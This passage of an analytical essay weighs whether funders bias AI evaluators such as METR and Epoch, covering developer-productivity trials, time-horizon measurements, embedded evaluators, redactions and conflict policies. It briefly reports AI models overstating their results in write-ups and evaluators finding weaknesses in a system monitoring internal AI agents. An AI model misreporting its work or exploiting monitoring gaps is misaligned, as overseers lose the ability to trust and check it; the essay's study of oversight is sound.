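A later study, Dodsworth's *Double standards*, found that from 1991 to 2012 Western observers were less likely to allege serious fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere, but Western strategic interests didn't explain the difference. In the first decade, it arose partly because observers tolerated flawed elections that were better than the previous ones. In the second, countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to face allegations of fraud, the opposite of what one would expect if observers were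 protecting governments their own side funded. A reader who uses a list of funders to predict which way the findings will lean may therefore be wrong.

### What interviews with nuclear analysts can show

In interviews, Egeland and Pelopidas learned of a canceled project and of arguments that had been softened, neither of which a comparison of published reports would have revealed. If funders' influence mostly keeps things from being said, asking people may be the only way to learn about it.

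But interviews can't measure how large the effect is. An analyst may blame a funder for a cut that an editor would have made anyway, or may be too embarrassed to admit making a cut because of a funder. Interviews are also bad at detecting whether funding affects who gets to be an analyst, because analysts who already agreed with a funder may never have felt any pressure. That effect could be larger than any self-censorship the interviews reveal.

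News coverage can make such findings sound more certain or more sinister than they are. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) says that the nuclear industry "works to censor its critics," although the study's interviewees mostly described self-censorship.

Researchers could compare reports from think tanks that take money from nuclear weapons producers with reports from groups that don't. In 2021 Responsible Statecraft named FAS and the Arms Control Association as groups that had accepted no such money in the past year. But any difference between the reports would be hard to interpret, because people who want fewer nuclear weapons are more likely to work at the Arms Control Association in the first place.

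### What carries over to philanthropy

A foundation that pays for a report on nuclear weapons or AI usually isn't selling what the report judges, so it has nothing like the Gujarat factory's pollution to hide. It also tends to wait until a grant ends before dropping a monitor, while a factory could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

Foundations choose whom to fund, however, and that can change what the public reads without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten research groups lean toward alarm about some danger, ten lean toward calm, and all publish equally often. A donor funds only the first ten, which then publish twice as many reports as before. Every group still reports what it believes, but the share of alarming reports rises from half to two-thirds.

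The Gujarat experiment can't show how much the choice of auditor affects what gets reported. Its most convincing comparison excluded that effect by following the same audit firms in both systems. In philanthropy, the choice of which monitor to fund may account for most of a funder's influence on what gets reported.

A second gap is that only the study of Amnesty looked for exaggerated danger, and it found little. The studies of auditors, credit raters and election observers mostly found that payers got gentler findings, and the drug studies found that sponsors got more favorable ones. So there is good evidence that money can soften a judgment, but much less evidence either way about whether it can inflate a warning. The Gujarat study is therefore weak support for the claim that AI-risk donors must be buying alarm.

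A foundation with more good applicants than money could provide better evidence by choosing among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare what the winners and losers published on the same questions over the next few years, and any systematic difference would come from the grant. The losers might publish less or shut down, so the study would need to ask both groups for their views directly. To measure selection as well, it would have to compare the applicants with similar groups that never applied, and record which applicants the foundation rejected before the lottery.

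Researchers could also study what happens when donors leave a field. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations stopped funding nuclear security work as early as the 1990s because they saw little chance of changing policy. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations left more recently for similar reasons. These foundations didn't leave because a particular analyst had displeased them, so researchers could compare the same analysts' work before and after, using analysts with other funders as a benchmark. This would resemble the S&P study, but the comparison would be weaker if analysts who lost one funder started writing to please the next, as they may.

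Researchers could also give the same evidence to monitors with different funders and ask each separately for a probability of danger. If the answers differed, the researchers could check what the analysts had said before they got their grants. Earlier disagreement would suggest that funders had selected analysts whose views they shared, whereas a split that emerged only after the grants would suggest pressure from funders. To test whether funding affects which subjects monitors choose, researchers could repeat the count of Amnesty's reports for a range of monitors and include each one's funders in the analysis.

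None of the studies described here used these designs to test the influence of private foundations. Kelley comes closest, but considers donors together with the interests of member governments, which have more power over an observer mission than most foundations have over a grantee. Readers can still make a rough before-and-after comparison. If a monitor's lead researchers became more alarmed soon after a large grant, readers can check whether researchers with different funding also became more alarmed at that time. If they did, new evidence is a more likely explanation than the money.

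## Do AI watchdogs' findings follow their funders' views?

Critics accuse AI watchdogs of raising alarm because donors who fear a catastrophe pay them to. Critics also accuse them of going easy on the AI companies, especially Anthropic, with which they share money, staff and friends. Some findings that fit one accusation count against the other, so the published record provides at least a rough test of both.

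### The charge that donors buy alarm

Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes the argument that Weiss-Blatt and Sacks make. It has four steps:

1. A few rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe, above all Moskovitz, pay for most of the groups that warn about one.
2. These donors want the public and lawmakers to share their fear.
3. The groups publish more alarming things than they would without the money.
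4. Public distrust of AI therefore comes from the money and not from the technology.

The first step is right about Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its listed gifts from Coefficient Giving, but less clearly right about METR. The second is plausible, although Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it also expects enormous benefits from AI. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which a map of who funds whom can't establish. The map would look the same if the donors had found people who already shared their worries, or if the worries were justified.

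For the fourth step, Sacks cites polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, points out that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. These donors talk most about other dangers.

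Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) adds that watchdogs have a motive of their own. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a cycle in which safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear prompts calls to give evaluators more power. A blog post, *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, makes a similar complaint about METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR concluded that proper checking requires deep access to a company's internal systems, and such access would give evaluators a permanent role.

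This version of the argument doesn't depend on there being a donor, and evaluators do gain from the access they ask for. But an evaluator who couldn't do the job from outside would ask for the same access. The foundation's other complaints about METR, such as that its chief executive supports open borders, have no bearing on whether METR's findings are right.

### The charge that watchdogs are too close to the companies

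*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve groups that includes METR. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member group, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and a Georgetown University center funded by effective altruist donors.

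Bak-Coleman then applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He invites readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving." The comparison is effective, but it concerns whether people will accept the evaluators as legitimate. Bak-Coleman doesn't examine any of their findings, and he says explicitly that both perception and actual influence matter to his argument.

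In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens METR accepts could also be worth millions of dollars.

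Gyges also reports that METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a large American research organization. METR's donor list doesn't make this link obvious. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits to having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the RAND money was part of that, it made up about a seventh.

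Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could end its access whenever it liked. For those reasons, METR would be a weak check on a trillion-dollar company even if its staff had no friends there who might bias them.

### Where the two charges conflict

If donors' money leads watchdogs to report alarming findings, we would expect them to seldom publish reassuring results, and to play down the ones they do publish. We would expect reassuring results about the companies' models to be common, and findings that embarrass a company to be rare, if watchdogs are lenient because they are friendly with the companies.

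A company may welcome some kinds of alarm. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means shaping the rules in a company's own favor, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. A warning that AI is becoming very powerful also advertises it. So it helps to sort findings by whom they would suit. In this table, a finding suits donors if it supports their case for worrying, whether or not they are glad to hear it.

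| Finding | Donors who fear catastrophe | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable or useful than people think | Doesn't suit | Doesn't suit |
| AI is powerful and improving fast | Suits | Could go either way |
| A company's safeguards or claims are weak | Suits | Doesn't suit |
| A new model is not yet very dangerous | Doesn't suit | Suits |

The first kind of result is the most persuasive evidence of independence because it disappoints both sides. The second kind is almost no help in telling the two charges apart.

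### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR's best-known result of the first kind came from a randomized trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each of 246 jobs, whether the programmer could use AI tools. They measured the change in average completion time:

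change = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish jobs with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, had predicted 38 percent.

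The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so there was decent evidence that AI slowed these programmers down, but the size of the effect was uncertain. Becker and colleagues also warned that the programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less room to help, and that later models might do better.

METR (2025) described its staff's debate over how to present this result. Many of them believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that the world was unprepared. They considered a headline saying that developers overestimate the speedup from AI, a finding that had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. They instead put the slowdown in the title of the main chart, partly because they might be wrong about how fast AI was advancing. Readers can see the chart for themselves but have only METR's word for the reasons behind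 it.

METR has since switched to the milder wording in at least one place, its donation page, which says the trial found that developers overestimate how much AI tools help them but doesn't mention that the tools slowed them down. METR probably didn't make this change to please donors, since it had considered the overestimate the more reliable finding from the start, and by 2026 the slowdown was out of date.

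In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to cut completion time by 18 percent for the ten who had also been in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outsider's reanalysis of METR's public data, put the overall speedup at about 6 percent.

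METR thought these figures were probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. A group that wanted alarming numbers could have led with the 18 percent figure.

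A later survey is also hard to reconcile with the first charge. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and on average they said it had doubled. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects its staff had the trial in mind, which would mean they took an unwelcome result seriously.

### Can AI invent a better way to train AI?

Many safety-focused donors fear that AI will soon do AI research by itself, with each generation of models quickly building a stronger one. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested part of this idea in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found, which the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved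 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

This result suited neither Epoch's main donor nor two of its clients, OpenAI and Anthropic. The test covered one problem, and a model that failed it could still speed up much other research.

Another team had reached a similar conclusion that July by a different method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves, according to the papers' original authors. The team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeared on the website of AI as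 Normal Technology, a project that doubts AI will transform the world as fast as many safety-focused donors expect. Epoch, which has one dominant safety-focused donor, got much the same answer as a team with a more skeptical audience, and that agreement is better evidence of Epoch's accuracy than anything on its funding page.

Other work has also produced reassuring results. METR (2026) lists a March 2026 note reporting that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test. If so, high scores on that test overstate how useful the models are.

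### METR's measurements of task length

METR's most influential result points the other way. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, a more than thousandfold increase.

To measure this, METR collects software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It runs a model on all of them and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to a task's length, t:

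p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the model's "time horizon," the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 33 percent of eight-hour tasks. So a model with a four-hour horizon does not reliably finish four-hour tasks.

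*How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 tasks "ruled AI discourse in 2025." The best models that year had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also suggests that time horizons may depend too much on the shape of the curve and may add little to an ordinary accuracy score. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects to the very wide confidence intervals. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours.

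Some of these problems are more relevant to the charge of alarmism than others. Having few tasks can push an estimate up or down. Training on similar problems pushes it up, as does using only tasks that a computer can score, since real work is messier. Readers who forget about the 50 percent success rate also overestimate what AI can do. But all the critics quoted here treat these as ordinary flaws in difficult work, and two of the posts praise METR for attempting it. METR has said that many people thought the result covered all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score, and that it wished it had been clearer.

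Government testing gives the trend some support. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute is one of METR's funders, but it ran its own tests on a different set of skills. This agreement counts for less if the tests share flaws. In a discussion published by Transformer, a newsletter about AI, a critic who had written an essay attacking METR's graph argued that other benchmarks share too many sources of error to confirm it. Even so, the critic called the graph "decent evidence" that AI is getting better at software engineering.

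The slowdown and the time horizons may both be accurate. The trial measured how much AI helped experts who already knew a large project well, while the time horizons measure what models can do alone on tidy, self-contained tasks. METR published both within a few months of each other in 2025, and critics who accuse it of exaggerating tend to mention only one of the two results.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

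The second charge is easiest to test on Anthropic, and one of METR's results fits it well. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects that take several weeks. METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR admitted that these tests could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It based its judgment partly on how earlier models had progressed and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

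A donor who wanted alarm would have found more cause for it in the tasks that no other public model had solved, so this finding counts against the first charge. But the finding also suited Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been as willing to reassure people about a company it had no ties to.

METR later disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, also gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),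 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and "less than two" is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. A watchdog trying to protect the company could easily have let its wording stand. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

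This is only moderate evidence of METR's independence, because it isn't clear that the finding hurt Anthropic. At about the same time, the company told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and Amodei was already arguing that the industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building AI. It would be much stronger evidence if METR advised against releasing a model that Anthropic was about to sell.

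The finding also suited donors who fear rapid progress, and outsiders can do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The range is also wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Forecasters can't check the finding independently because, as Mowshowitz notes, METR's report itself led many people to expect faster progress.

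Epoch's study doesn't refute it either. AI that runs experiments and writes code could help a company's researchers get much more done, even if it can't come up with a good new training method on its own.

### Which subjects get left out

A watchdog's choice of subjects needs to be checked separately from its findings. METR's updates page listed 35 posts between June 2023 and November 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about discrimination, privacy, fraud or lost jobs. The page leaves out METR's research papers, including the developer trial, but those are mostly about what AI can do. METR has never claimed to cover every harm.

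Fourteen of the posts on the same list date from 2026. Six of those assess Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring systems, three concern OpenAI, and none deals mainly with Google or Meta. This is evidence against the view that METR ignores Anthropic, but it may also mean that a company that gives evaluators less access attracts less criticism, even if it is less safe.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how to audit AI systems, is among those who argue that donors' priorities draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A rich donor who pays for research on human extinction attracts researchers, journalists and lawmakers to that subject, while people whom a faulty system has wrongly accused of fraud or turned down for a job have no comparable backer. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Marcus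 (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, make the broader point without blaming donors in particular. Marcus argues that constant talk of doom has made things worse.

Some of the evidence comes from people who depend on the money. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington says that policymakers have come to take extinction risk for granted because they hear about it so often, and complains that Washington has ignored research on whether the risk exists. The researcher spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. Egeland and Pelopidas heard similar fears about funding from nuclear analysts. One anonymous interview can't show how common the fear is among AI researchers, though people who have it are unlikely to come forward.

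The usual reply is that present harms are no reason to dismiss future ones. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* discusses an analogy with climate change, in which the wildfires that warming already causes are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. A reader objected that the famine would be a later stage of the same process that causes the wildfires, whereas today's narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence. The objection gives some reason to doubt a forecast of doom, but it doesn't show that studying the possibility takes anything away from people harmed today.

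Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's existence made people more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

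Research money and lawmakers' time may be more limited than worry. A Senate committee has limited hours for hearings, and a young researcher has one career. It is harder to tell whether donors' AI safety grants take money from other work. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he might have given more to malaria prevention and nothing to work on biased algorithms, in which case his AI safety grants took no money from that work. Raji's argument is therefore stronger about attention and talent than about funding.

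### How safety-focused donors choose

The large institutional donors in AI safety may easily favor people with familiar views because of how they choose grants. They appear to judge most applications for AI governance work informally, relying on grantmakers' personal judgment rather than the written scoring systems that many older foundations use. Nearly all of these grantmakers learned the job within effective altruism. They also get little feedback on whether a grant worked, because nobody can observe whether a policy paper reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

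But the funders don't seem to be trying to spread as much alarm as possible. US AI governance seems to have about three researchers for every advocate, and advocates complain that donors neglect them. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, has written that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from years of work behind the scenes rather than from "splashy public communications." A grantmaker who believes that has little reason to spend most of the money on alarming the public, but might still prefer to fund researchers who are alarmed about AI.

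Outsiders can't measure this preference, because they see only the winning applications. Donors could help by publishing their criteria and some information about rejected applications.

### What a handful of findings can prove

Finding at least two reassuring results among ten of a watchdog's findings hardly helps a reader tell whether the watchdog is honest or biased. Suppose half of an honest watchdog's findings are reassuring. If a reader picks ten at random, the chance that at least two are reassuring is about 99 percent. If a biased watchdog with the same results quietly drops half of the reassuring ones, they make up a third of what it publishes, and the chance is still about 90 percent.

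If the watchdog suppressed nearly all reassuring findings, so that they made up only one in 20 of those it published, the chance would drop to about 9 percent. A few good counterexamples can therefore rule out a crude version of the first charge, that donors get whatever alarm they pay for, but they can't rule out a moderate tilt toward donors' views.

The findings discussed here aren't a random sample either. The developer trial is famous because it surprised people, and several other results came to attention because someone was arguing about METR. The case against the second charge is even weaker, because it rests mainly on a few disagreements between METR and Anthropic, which may not have minded them much.

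Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of AI watchdogs' findings by funder. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as alarming, since a result that frightened people in 2024 might look tame two years later. One possible way around this is to collect experts' predictions before announcing a result, as METR did in its developer trial, where it found AI much less helpful than the experts had predicted. If watchdogs did this routinely, anyone could check whether groups with safety-focused donors were more likely than other groups to find AI more capable than experts had predicted.

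## Evaluators inside AI companies and the rules meant to keep them independent

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Several leading companies endorsed the idea in the autumn of 2026, and some began to try it. Embedded evaluators see evidence they could not get from outside, but only as long as the company is willing to have them.

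### How access can act as payment

Access to a company's secret data benefits an evaluator by letting it publish findings nobody else has, which helps it attract donors and staff. An evaluator that offends the company may not be invited back. METR also benefits from free tokens, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

Nobody has to make a threat. Suppose that after each assessment there is a probability p that the company invites the evaluator back. If p stays the same, the expected number of further assessments is:

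p / (1 − p)

If an AI company has a 90 percent chance of inviting an evaluator back after each evaluation, the evaluator can expect nine more evaluations. If a harsh report lowers that chance to 80 percent, the evaluator can expect only four, losing more than half of its expected future access.

METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It let any company leave partway through without the public knowing, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried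 not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good editing, but the other concessions matter more. Lawmakers and customers would like to know which company is the least careful, and METR avoided helping them compare. Companies could also leave silently, which could hide a withdrawal, the event that would best show a company using access as leverage. The report names four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and left.

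Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for a company's approval. In the pilot, the companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

Some evidence suggests that a company will tolerate criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR published its original review along with one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. But METR had agreed that the risk was very low, so this doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that the risk was high.

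Evaluators may also need to return to check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use. METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

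### The pledges and agreements of autumn 2026

Under Amodei's September proposal, embedded evaluators would check that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training of models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

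On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, but it said in the announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that neither source exists yet.

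Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of around $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract. But Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it might find it harder to say publicly that a tool its staff rely on is unsafe.

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers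 disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs rules about secrets, and an employee can break them while talking to a legitimate evaluator. Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. That would hurt embedded evaluators in particular, because much of what they learn comes from conversations with staff.

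On October 15 Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact material from a report before publication. The redactions must fall within categories of sensitive information set in advance, though Anthropic decides what belongs in each.

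*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning. The company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also said that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The largest user of Claude Code does not seem to fully meet that standard.

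OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four assessors. One of them is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes the current arrangements look more independent than they are. So does a comparison with the inspectors the US government stations at nuclear power plants, which Bak-Coleman thinks inspired the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies. A bank can't send an examiner home for writing a harsh report, because the examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. METR, as Gyges points out, has no such backing.

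Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators may also miss a danger if they test a model without the software that lets it act as an agent, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

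### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

Before the September pledges, METR had begun assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

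Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But a company that can drop a topic partway through can prevent findings it would otherwise want to redact.

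Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

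That interval understates the uncertainty. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR could have chosen a more alarming number, since Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so they are less likely to have just found what they were looking for.

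METR's figures don't settle its disagreement with Anthropic over "less than two" and "roughly two." METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, which fits the company's wording. The estimate is uncertain enough to fit METR's wording too, and the two statements aren't about exactly the same quantity.

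A better complaint is that Anthropic's public report was more definite than the private one. METR could point this out only because it had read both.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of the contribution from better methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

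Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and someone who wants AI to slow down should take it seriously. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which ones were necessary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second opinion would be most useful where evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR says much of the missing evidence did.

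Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on four companies, May | Redact non-public information or leave silently, but not block the public report | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
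| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 20 | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 5 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The review that Anthropic could veto came out with no redactions. It was based only on the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more of the company's secret material. A report may therefore have no redactions because the evaluator saw little worth redacting, so readers should check what the evaluator had access to before treating the lack of redactions as a good sign.

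Ajeya Cotra of METR had set a higher standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which ones are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. The November assessment fell well short, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

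Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word for this work yet. An auditor checks precise claims against settled standards, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for that. If Cotra is right, readers should trust an evaluator's approval of a company's safety practices less than an accountant's approval of its books.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He suggests that Congress see the full version, and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator, with different funders, could also read the unredacted version and announce whether it agrees. That would keep the redacted material secret and still give readers a check on METR's judgment.

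#### The job offer

One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. To its credit, METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. But a review may not undo every possible effect of the conflict. Someone hoping for a job could ask gentler questions in an interview, and a colleague who read only the results might not notice.

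### The letter, AEF-1 and METR's conflict policy

The AI Evaluator Forum published its own terms on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

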